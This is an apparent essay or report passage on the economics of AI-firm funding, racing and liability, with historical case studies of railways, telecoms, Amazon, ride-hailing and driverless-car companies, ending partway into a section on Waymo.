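The reversal comes when firms start to race for something they expect to be bad for them. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, extends this argument. If every player suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, the damage does not affect any player's decision, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. The argument is weaker if a firm's own entry makes the catastrophe noticeably more likely.

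A hypothetical race illustrates another reason money might or might not improve safety. Two firms each have $1 billion to divide between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending on speed, and a firm that loses or causes a disaster gets nothing. If the winner has spent s billion dollars on safety, its chance of avoiding disaster is s/(s + 1). Each firm then does best by spending 56% of its budget on safety, which leaves a 64% chance of disaster.

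If each firm has $10 billion, the share it spends on safety falls to 32%, but the amount rises from $0.56 billion to $3.2 billion and the chance of disaster drops to 24%. So a shrinking safety share, which looks like evidence of a race, doesn't prove that disaster is becoming more likely.

That result depends on safety costing the same however capable the model is. Suppose instead that faster work produces a more dangerous model, so that the chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of the budget spent on safety. Both firms then spend two-thirds of their budgets on safety, and the chance of disaster is one-third, whether they have $1 billion or $10 billion. If the danger grew faster still, extra money would make disaster more likely. Whether investors' money makes AI safer therefore depends partly on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve.

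Economists disagree about whether adding competitors raises the risk. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more risk. But Polborn (2025), in an earlier paper of his own, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that further ones make everyone less reckless. Competition creates danger in all these models, but it is less clear whether merging five firms into three would help.

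### The harm that shareholders do not pay for

The law limits a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its maker is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion. They would refuse to spend $30 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, although society would gain a net $70 billion from it.

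The gap opens only when the damage exceeds the value of the company.

| Damage, with a 1% chance | Expected harm to society | Most that shareholders count | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | 15% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $15 billion | 1.5% |

Limited liability therefore gives a firm this valuable no reason to be careless about ordinary accidents, but it makes the size of the damage from the worst accidents almost irrelevant to how much safety the firm chooses.

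These are upper limits, because they assume the firm would pay for any harm it caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, notes that firms have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If victims could prove their case only one time in three, shareholders would give a third as much weight to damage the firm could afford to pay for.

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a firm takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity under a rule that makes it liable for all the harm it causes. This is because it treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets.

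Lenders face a similar problem, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a company owes $100 million and must choose between two projects. One will certainly bring in $110 million. The other has an even chance of bringing in $180 million or nothing, so it is worth $90 million on average. Shareholders would get $10 million from the safe project but an average of $40 million from the gamble, because the lenders take most of the loss when it fails.

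Lenders can anticipate that shareholders will be tempted to gamble, so they charge more interest or forbid the gamble in the loan contract. Shareholders therefore bear the consequences of that temptation. But a stranger whom an AI system might harm has no contract with the firm and nothing to bargain with.

A firm's value affects how much danger its shareholders will accept. Suppose releasing a model early would earn $40 billion if all went well, but would also carry a 5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster that would bankrupt the firm.

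| | Firm worth $1.5 trillion | Firm worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from early release | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $75 billion | $5 billion |
| Shareholders' choice | Wait | Release |

The expected harm to the public is $100 billion in both cases. Investors who believe in a firm's distant future raise its value today, so it has more to lose in an accident. This is an argument for patient investors. It also suggests that a firm becomes more dangerous as its investors lose faith in it, even if it is in no hurry to raise its next round.

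Racing weakens this protection. A valuable firm that expects to lose nearly everything to a faster rival no longer has a secure $1.5 trillion to protect by waiting. This is the case e = 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A shareholder whose shares would be worthless after either a defeat or a disaster has no financial reason to prefer the defeat. However, founders and investors would also have to live through the disaster, and some of them care about more than their shares.

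Gan's common rule doesn't solve this problem, because it sets the pace that is best for the labs' owners. The remaining 6% chance of catastrophe is what the owners would accept counting only their own losses.

### How much safety would society want?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. US policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, a result that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also reports. Jones does not count future generations in this estimate.

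One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. No single firm could spend the amount Jones has in mind, but firms need not supply all of it, since governments can pay for research too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a much higher figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is at the very bottom of the range that AI experts give. But this is what society should give up to guarantee a good outcome, and no available spending can do that. Jones's figure is more useful because it allows for spending that only partly works.

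Both estimates concern money, and neither implies that AI should wait indefinitely. Delay would harm society if AI would cure diseases or make people much richer. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that the risk worth taking depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich, and on whether AI would lengthen their lives.

Firms ignore part of this benefit as well as part of the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when the two omissions cancel. A firm without competitors releases its model at the right time for society if

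harm to others / harm the firm pays for = benefit to customers / profit

"Harm to others" is the part the firm doesn't pay for, and "benefit to customers" is what customers gain beyond the price. If customers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would make it too cautious. The firm in the earlier example counted 15% of the harm, so it would be too reckless unless its customers gained at least $5.70 for each dollar of profit. That is plausible for some AI services, but it is a large gain to assume.

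With two firms, even a perfectly chosen level of liability may not make both release at the right time. Choi and colleagues find that an advantage to being first on the market can make both release too early. When the firms' models have similar flaws and private testing is poor, each may instead release too late, waiting for the other to discover the problems.

### Liability, insurance and customers

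Courts can make firms count more of the harm they cause, but only up to what the firms can lose. Shareholders can also lose more than victims receive. A firm with a market value of $1.5 trillion might have $250 billion in cash and credit, roughly Anthropic's position in November, and a disaster would wipe out much of the remaining value before any court ruled.

Insurance might help with both problems. Shavell noted that a firm unable to pay for all the damage it might cause has little reason to buy full cover, since part of the premium would protect only the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that governments should require frontier AI firms to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would insist on minimum safety measures because they would have to pay if a catastrophe happened.

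This works only if insurers can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If they can't, they must charge both the same, and a firm with full cover has even less reason to be careful. Cover would also be limited, since no insurer could pay $10 trillion. A policy that paid up to $100 billion would add little to what a $1.5 trillion firm already has to lose, but a great deal to what a $5 billion start-up has to lose. At the largest firms, the main benefit would be that an outsider with money at risk inspects their work.

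Customers also push firms to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a market in which businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it fails. They will pay more for a safer model, so its developer recovers some of its safety spending. Competition among these businesses generally increases safety investment, whereas a race among developers can reduce it. But customer pressure covers only accidents that cost the buyers money, not harm to third parties.

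### Investors who own the rivals too

An investor who owns equal stakes in two competing firms doesn't mind which one wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, e would then be 0, and both teams would choose complete safety if the owners set policy. If an investor owned twice as much of one firm as of the other, e would be about 0.5.

An investor who owns the whole market also loses money when a disaster hurts other companies. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, suppose $4 trillion would fall on other listed companies. Any investor with 5% of the AI firm would pay $1.5 billion of the $30 billion precaution. One who owned no other shares would avoid an expected loss of only $0.75 billion and would refuse. A fund that held 5% of every company would avoid an expected loss of $2.75 billion, because the precaution would also protect its other holdings, so it would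 support the spending.

The best-known evidence on whether common owners change how firms compete comes from US airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices across routes that differed in how much of the competing airlines the same investment funds owned. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two managers' airline holdings for reasons unrelated to air fares. Prices rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

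Critics have disputed both the measure and the result. The measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route, and those shares can change for the same reasons that prices do. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found that the link with prices came from the passenger shares, not ownership. The results also depended on how much control shareholders have over a bankrupt airline, and several large airlines went bankrupt in those years. It is also unclear how a fund would raise fares, since fund managers don't set them. One suggestion is that common owners approve pay schemes that give airline managers less reason to compete for market share.

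The airline evidence is too contested to support a confident claim about AI, and weaker price competition does not necessarily make products safer. Still, the ownership of AI firms overlaps considerably. Google owns 14% of Anthropic. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main shareholders, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which has also backed OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Index funds can now hold Anthropic alongside Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

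Google's stake in Anthropic is too small to change Google's incentives much. If Google loses a dollar of profit to Anthropic, it gets back about 14 cents through its stake, so e is about 0.86. If two otherwise equal teams held such stakes in each other, the chance of disaster in the simplest version of the race would fall from 50% to 42%. Anthropic owns no similar stake in Google, so the real effect should be smaller.

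Many of the shared owners are also suppliers, and gain from the race whichever lab wins. A supplier that owns parts of several labs may therefore prefer a faster race, whereas a fund that owns the whole economy would have good reason to want a slower one. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned about cloud companies taking stakes in AI labs as part of "circular financing". *The AI investment race*, a 2026 working paper from the same institution, estimates that competition for a few dominant positions has pushed investment about 50% above the efficient level. Shared stakes have evidently not prevented this overinvestment.

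## Earlier industries that expanded on losses and then consolidated

Investors paid for years of low prices in railways, telephone networks, online shopping and taxi rides before they did the same in AI. Enough time has passed to see which investors recovered their money and what happened to safety after prices rose.

### US railways, 1870s to 1900s

The Baltimore & Ohio Railroad first raised money mostly by selling shares, some of them to the city of Baltimore, which wanted trade with the West. It later turned to bonds, and lenders trusted it because it had paid dividends for years. In 1874 it reached Chicago and became one of five lines competing for traffic to the Atlantic ports. *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908) describes the price wars that followed.

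The price of shipping 100 pounds of grain by rail from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents to 30 cents between December 1873 and March 1875. Albert Fink, who administered the railways' price agreements, testified in 1879 that 15 cents just covered the cost of hauling it. By early 1885 some shippers were paying 8 to 10 cents. Prices that low fail even the lenient test for predatory pricing that Areeda and Turner later proposed. The railways cut prices to test one another's strength, and their agreements to stop seldom lasted.

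Through most of this period, the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad kept paying dividends of 8% to 10% a year while its debts grew. Interest and other fixed charges took 16% of its net earnings in 1874 and 63% in 1884. Its backers were patient partly because the dividends hid how badly it was doing.

In 1887 a group of bankers that included J. P. Morgan's firms offered the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad new money if it brought in competent managers and stopped fighting the other lines for New York traffic. The new president began a proper review of the accounts, but the Garrett family, which controlled about half the votes, replaced him within a year. The company went bankrupt in 1896.

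A financial panic ended lenders' patience with much of the US railway industry, and courts took over more than 27,000 miles of line in 1893 alone. Bradstreet's, a business weekly, estimated that about 24% of the country's mileage was run by receivers, the managers whom courts appoint to run a bankrupt company. The trains kept running, and creditors gave up part of what the railways owed them. Bankers often then held the shareholders' votes for several years, an arrangement called a voting trust. *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation* (Tufano, 1997) credits these trusts with helping to make later defaults less likely. By 1906, seven groups of owners controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

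As the railways consolidated, the average charge for moving a ton of freight one mile rose from 0.72 cents in 1899 to 0.78 cents in 1904, a smaller increase than in prices generally. Railway income after operating expenses still rose by 73% between 1899 and 1906, because traffic boomed.

The railways' safety record was much worse than their finances. Brakemen on freight trains climbed along the tops of moving cars to turn the hand brakes and stood between cars to couple them with a link and pin. In 1889 more than 90% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. This was partly because George Westinghouse's air brake did not work on long freight trains until about 1887, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. But a railway that could pay a 10% dividend could have afforded some brakes. It had little financial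 reason to buy them, because workers' deaths cost it little. Only about half of the families recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

No railway could solve the problem alone, because freight cars travelled over many companies' tracks and a coupler worked only with a matching one on the next car. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 gave all railways in interstate commerce until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the driver to control the train. The regulator extended the deadline to August 1900, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). A newspaper report headed *Ask Still Further Time* describes railway officials citing delays and great expense.

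The rates below come from McDonald's yearly counts of trainmen and of accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars.

| Year | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

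Most of the fall in the death rate came before 1898, when railways were already fitting couplers but a depression had also reduced traffic. The fall in injuries after 1897 is better evidence that the law worked, because it continued while traffic was growing. The improvement also started from a very bad position, since the International Labour Office's 1920s report *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* called the original American system extremely dangerous. By 1901 American trainmen were dying in coupling accidents at about the same rate as British trainmen, who still coupled by hand.

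Other dangers got worse. The next table uses Aldrich's death rates, with the third row calculated from the others.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Everything else | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The death rate for all railway employees was 2.67 per thousand in 1889 and 2.50 in 1901. Official figures in Richards's *Railroad Accidents* imply a rate of 2.80 for the year to June 1904. The price wars had ended and profits were rising, but the work was as dangerous as before, except where the law had required a particular device. The lasting improvement came after 1908, when Congress made it easier for injured railway workers to win damages. A death that had cost a railway perhaps $200 now cost it $2,000,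 Aldrich writes, and death rates declined steadily after 1910.

### US telecoms, 1996 to 2003

In 1996 Congress opened the telephone business to more competition, just as engineers were learning to send far more data through each optical fibre. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. Banks and bondholders supplied much of the money because they expected internet traffic to fill any cable that a company could lay.

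Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but a widely repeated claim at the time was that it doubled every 100 days. Over three years, traffic grows eightfold at the actual rate and almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate. Several companies built networks for the claimed rate, and each expected to win a large share of the traffic.

Prices collapsed because a finished cable costs almost nothing to use. Owners were better off accepting any payment above that small cost than leaving the fibre unused, even if those payments would never cover the cost of construction. AI firms have the same problem with the cost of training a model.

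Telecom firms had borrowed heavily, so falling prices soon left them unable to pay interest. Worldwide, the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion of value, according to Noam (2006). Some managers hid the damage from investors. WorldCom, the second-largest US long-distance company, faked $3.8 billion of profit, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002).

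The cables remained after the companies that built them failed. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold international networks worth over $30 billion to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, or about 13 cents on the dollar. To make a 10% return, an owner who spent $1 billion building a network must earn $100 million a year, while a buyer who paid $130 million for it needs only $13 million. The new owner can therefore charge prices that would ruin a competitor who paid the full cost, so each cheap sale makes the next bankruptcy more likely.

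Global Crossing, which had laid cables across the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean state-owned company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Investors had valued WorldCom at some $180 billion in 1999. Verizon, which had a steady income from local telephone service, bought what remained of it in 2006 for about $8.5 billion. The investors had been right that the world would need the networks, but they still lost nearly everything. Long-distance capacity stayed cheap even after the mergers because so much spare fibre was already in the ground.

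In telecoms, the closest equivalent to a safety concern was whether people could still call for help. AP's *FCC Chairman, Telecommunications Leaders Say Services Will Remain Intact* reports that senators raised this at the 2002 hearing and that the heads of three troubled companies said they expected no major disruption. A bankrupt company has good reason to keep its network running, since customers pay more than the network costs to run. That incentive did not protect research. Noam found that capital investment fell by half and that research and development "withered". A failing AI firm could likewise keep selling its existing models for some time after dismissing the people who study their dangers.

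### Amazon

Defenders of large losses probably cite Amazon more than any other company, but it is a poor precedent for them. Amazon went public in 1997, three years after its founding, and borrowed about $2 billion through convertible bonds in 1999 and early 2000. Investors hoped it would dominate online shopping. In 2000, its worst year, it spent about $1.31 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $2.60 for OpenAI in 2025.

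| Amazon, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.8 | −0.86 | −1.41 | −0.13 |
| 2012 | 61.1 | +0.68 | −0.04 | +4.2 |
| 2014 | 89.0 | +0.18 | −0.24 | +6.8 |

Amazon's net losses from its founding through 2002 totaled about $3 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in a single quarter of 2026 was more than three times as large.

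Amazon's reputation for never making a profit comes from the small losses it reported again in 2012 and 2014. But it had operating profits in both years, and it spent billions of dollars of cash from its customers on warehouses and data centres.

Growth brought in cash, because shoppers pay at once and a retailer can pay its suppliers later. Suppose a shop buys $8 million of goods a day, sells them after 30 days and pays for them after 60. At any time, it holds $240 million that it owes suppliers for goods it has already sold. If it doubles its sales, it holds $480 million. AI firms, by contrast, have to order computing power years ahead, so their growth can require cash long before it produces any.

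Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic looks something like Amazon in its later years, since it took in cash in the first half of 2026 despite reporting a loss.

Amazon's investors had limited patience. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that the company could run out of cash within a year. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and late 2001. Amazon responded by cutting 1,300 jobs and closing a warehouse, and then reported its first quarterly profit. It might have failed if it had not raised money just before the crash.

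Amazon sometimes used its wealth against a weaker rival. When Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, was growing quickly, Amazon cut its own nappy prices by up to 30%. According to Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013), Quidsi's managers estimated that Amazon would lose $100 million on nappies in three months. Quidsi struggled to raise more money and sold itself to Amazon in 2010 for about $545 million. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, accusing it of keeping prices high by punishing sellers who charged less elsewhere. Amazon denies this.

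Amazon's safety record suggests that profit alone does not ensure safer working conditions. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, when the company made an operating profit of $37 billion. An internal study had linked injuries to the speed at which people worked, and the Senate staff found that managers had rejected its proposals to relax the pace. Amazon called the study unsound and said its injury rates were improving, but it could have afforded a slower pace whether or not the study was right.

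### Ride-hailing

Uber, Lyft and China's Didi raised money from venture funds, then from much larger investors such as SoftBank and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The idea was that more drivers would mean shorter waits, which would attract more riders and then more drivers, until only one company was left in each city. But drivers can run two apps on one phone and riders can easily compare them, so the leader had to keep spending to keep its lead.

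In 2016 customers spent $19.2 billion on trips and deliveries booked through Uber, and the company had an operating loss of $3.0 billion, or about 16 cents for each dollar customers spent. Some of the loss came from food delivery and its self-driving unit, so the average subsidy to riders was less than 16 cents per dollar, but it was much larger in cities where Uber was competing hard with a rival.

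Competition was fiercest in China, where Uber's chief executive said the company was losing $1 billion a year. In August 2016 Uber gave its Chinese business to Didi for a stake of nearly 18%. Uber had spent about $2 billion in China, and at the end of 2018 it valued its remaining stake at about $8 billion. It lost the market but still made a large paper profit, because Didi was willing to give it equity to end the price war. Investors who expect a settlement like that have good reason to fund a company that is losing to a rival.

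Investors lost patience when ride-hailing companies needed to sell shares to the public. Uber listed in 2019 at $45 a share, less than the $48.77 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had paid three years earlier, and the shares fell on the first day. Lyft listed at $72 and was trading at about $13 at the end of 2024.

Fares then rose. The average US ride cost 92% more in July 2021 than in January 2018, according to the data firm Rakuten Intelligence, although a shortage of drivers during the pandemic explains part of the increase. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, after losing about $29 billion in the previous seven years. At its 2024 operating profit of $2.8 billion a year, Uber would need more than ten years to recover those losses.

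In 2014 Uber added a $1 "safe rides fee" to trips in the US and told riders that the money supported background checks, vehicle inspections and other precautions. Mike Isaac reported in *Super Pumped* (2019) that Uber had devised the fee mainly to improve its margin, collected nearly $500 million and never set the money aside for safety. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million to settle lawsuits over its safety claims, and renamed the charge a booking fee. Uber did spend money on safety in those years, and it didn't need a dedicated fund to do so. But the fee shows why a figure that a firm labels "safety" needs checking against what the firm bought with it.

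Didi's worst failures came after it had won the price war. In 2018, nearly two years after the deal with Uber, drivers on its carpooling service murdered two women in separate attacks. Another passenger had complained about the second driver the day before the attack, and Didi had not acted in time. Its founders apologised for years of "breathless expansion and capital", suspended the service and promised to stop judging the company by its growth. Didi no longer had a close rival, but its staff were still working to targets from the price war.

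Uber began publishing safety reports in 2019. The reports cover five categories of serious sexual assault in the US, alleged by both riders and drivers.

| Period | Trips | Reports of serious sexual assault | Reports per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 2.3 billion | 5,981 | 2.6 |
| 2021–22 | 1.8 billion | 2,717 | 1.5 |

The rate fell by about two-fifths while Uber was moving towards profit, which counts against the idea that shareholder pressure necessarily makes a service more dangerous. However, these figures count only the serious reports that Uber published. In August 2025 The New York Times reported, based on court records, that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022, about 32 for every serious one it had published. Uber said three-quarters of them concerned less serious behaviour, such as remarks about someone's appearance.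 The newspaper also found that Uber had tested measures that seemed to work, including matching women with women drivers, but had delayed requiring them or introducing them widely, partly out of concern for the business.

Economists disagree about whether ride-hailing has made the roads safer. In *The Cost of Convenience*, John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi used the services' staggered arrival across US cities to compare road deaths before and after, and found a rise of about 3%. The likely reason is extra traffic, since drivers cruise between fares and some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

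Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found the opposite in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021). Using Uber's own trip counts for each neighbourhood and month, they estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%. Trip counts are a better measure than arrival dates, which treat a city where Uber has just launched the same as one where it is everywhere. But Uber may have grown fastest in places where deaths would have fallen anyway, so the study doesn't settle the question. If they are right, the subsidy itself saved lives by making a ride home cheap enough for people who had been drinking.

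### What carries over to AI

Companies in these industries neglected safety both when money was plentiful and when it was short. The railways left freight cars without air brakes while paying generous dividends, then said brakes were too expensive after the financial crash. Safety improved most reliably when a rule applied to every company or when accidents became more expensive for the firm that caused them, though publicity probably helped at Uber and Didi.

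Investors who funded a company's losses often no longer owned it by the time the industry consolidated. A similar change of ownership could weaken an AI firm's safety promises, which may depend on its founders and early backers. A bankruptcy court sells a company's assets mainly to repay creditors, and the highest bidder for powerful models might not be the most careful one.

An AI firm's assets would also age much faster than a railway's. Track and fibre were still useful decades after the companies that laid them had failed. A model may be out of date in six months, so anyone who rescues an AI firm has to start paying for the next model almost at once rather than wait for demand to grow.

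Railways differ most from AI firms in the frequency and scale of their accidents. Railways had thousands of coupling injuries a year, so it was clear within a few years whether the new couplers worked. Suppose instead that an AI firm has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careless management doubles it to 2%. The careful firm would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 82% for the careless firm. Investors and regulators could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which firm was careful. Congress could also act on the railways after twenty years of deaths, but acting afterward may not be possible if a single AI accident is large enough to affect the whole world.

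These four cases are a biased sample, too. People remember Amazon because it won and WorldCom because it failed publicly, but they forget most of the companies that lost money and sold themselves for a modest price. Suppose 100 companies expand on losses, and five come to dominate their markets, 15 collapse in public and 80 disappear quietly. Someone who studies only the 20 famous ones will conclude that the strategy works 25% of the time, when it works 5% of the time. Safety records are biased in the same way, because a company that closes after three years seldom leaves one. Comparing firms that worked on the same technology at the same time but had different kinds of backers avoids some of this bias, if the comparison includes the firms that gave up.

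## Driverless cars: how three ways of funding losses affected safety

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each spent years and large sums trying to build a driverless taxi, and Uber and Cruise gave up. Uber's self-driving unit depended on a parent company that was itself losing investors' money. Cruise relied on General Motors (GM) and outside investors, and Waymo relied for over a decade on the profits of Google, now part of Alphabet.

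Driverless taxis looked like a winner-take-most market, because a company that had developed self-driving software could install it in any number of cars and would have no drivers to pay. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told Business Insider in 2016 that Uber would be finished if a rival launched a cheaper driverless service first.

### Uber and the Tempe crash

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, and by early 2018 the unit employed more than 1,000 people. Uber planned to list its shares in 2019. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the unit. The unit's staff expected him to visit in April and wanted to start a driverless service by the end of the year.

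On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between several labels, discarding her previous positions each time, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although they trained the cars' human operators to watch for this.

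The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake hard, because the engineers had programmed it to wait one second first to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. They had also programmed it not to use emergency braking if it could no longer prevent the crash, even though slowing down might have made the injuries less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. The operator was supposed to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

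Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried a second person to record unusual events. Uber removed that person so that it could run more cars. This was more to speed up testing than to save money. If a second operator cost $60,000 a year, adding one for each of the 254 operators in Tempe would have cost about $15 million, or 0.5% of Uber's operating loss in 2016. But with the same staff, putting two people in each car would have halved the number of cars on the road.

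Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Managers could watch video of operators at work but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the 2018 crash and said several contributing failures stemmed from Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's chairman said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of testing.

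The NTSB did not examine whether Uber's need for investors had caused any of this. The planned visit and the launch target suggest that the unit's managers felt pressure to show progress, but careless managers with secure funding could have made the same choices.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had put a second person back in each car, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second wait. In a simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. Before the crash, Uber had been unwilling to accept a delay that would probably have been shorter than those nine months.

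Investors were still willing to fund Uber's driverless-car unit after the death. In April 2019, a month before Uber listed its shares, Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso agreed to put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But Uber still had to persuade shareholders that it could make a profit. In December 2020 it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, a driverless-vehicle start-up, and invest $400 million in Aurora.

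### Cruise and the San Francisco crash

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016. In 2018 SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion, but would pay $1.35 billion only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. The next month GM bought SoftBank's shares and took over the remaining payment. GM had told its investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was aiming for $1 billion in 2025.

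In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

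Cruise's staff met regulators over the next few days but did not tell them about the dragging. They intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor connection prevented this in some meetings, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video, because its managers were preoccupied with showing that the human driver was to blame.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

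The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, on the day GM reported its quarterly earnings. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. The concealment probably hurt Cruise more than the accident alone would have, because regulators could no longer rely on what the company told them about its cars.

GM cut its spending on Cruise by about $1 billion in 2024. By then Cruise had had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024). GM's executives insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise's taxis (Mathews, 2024), but on 10 December 2024 they announced that they would stop funding them.

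GM attributed its decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis to growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*). GM was profitable throughout, so it could have kept funding the work. A unit with a rich parent can seem securely funded and still lose that funding if the parent's managers change their minds.

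### Waymo's slow start and fast expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took no outside investment until 2020, the year it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

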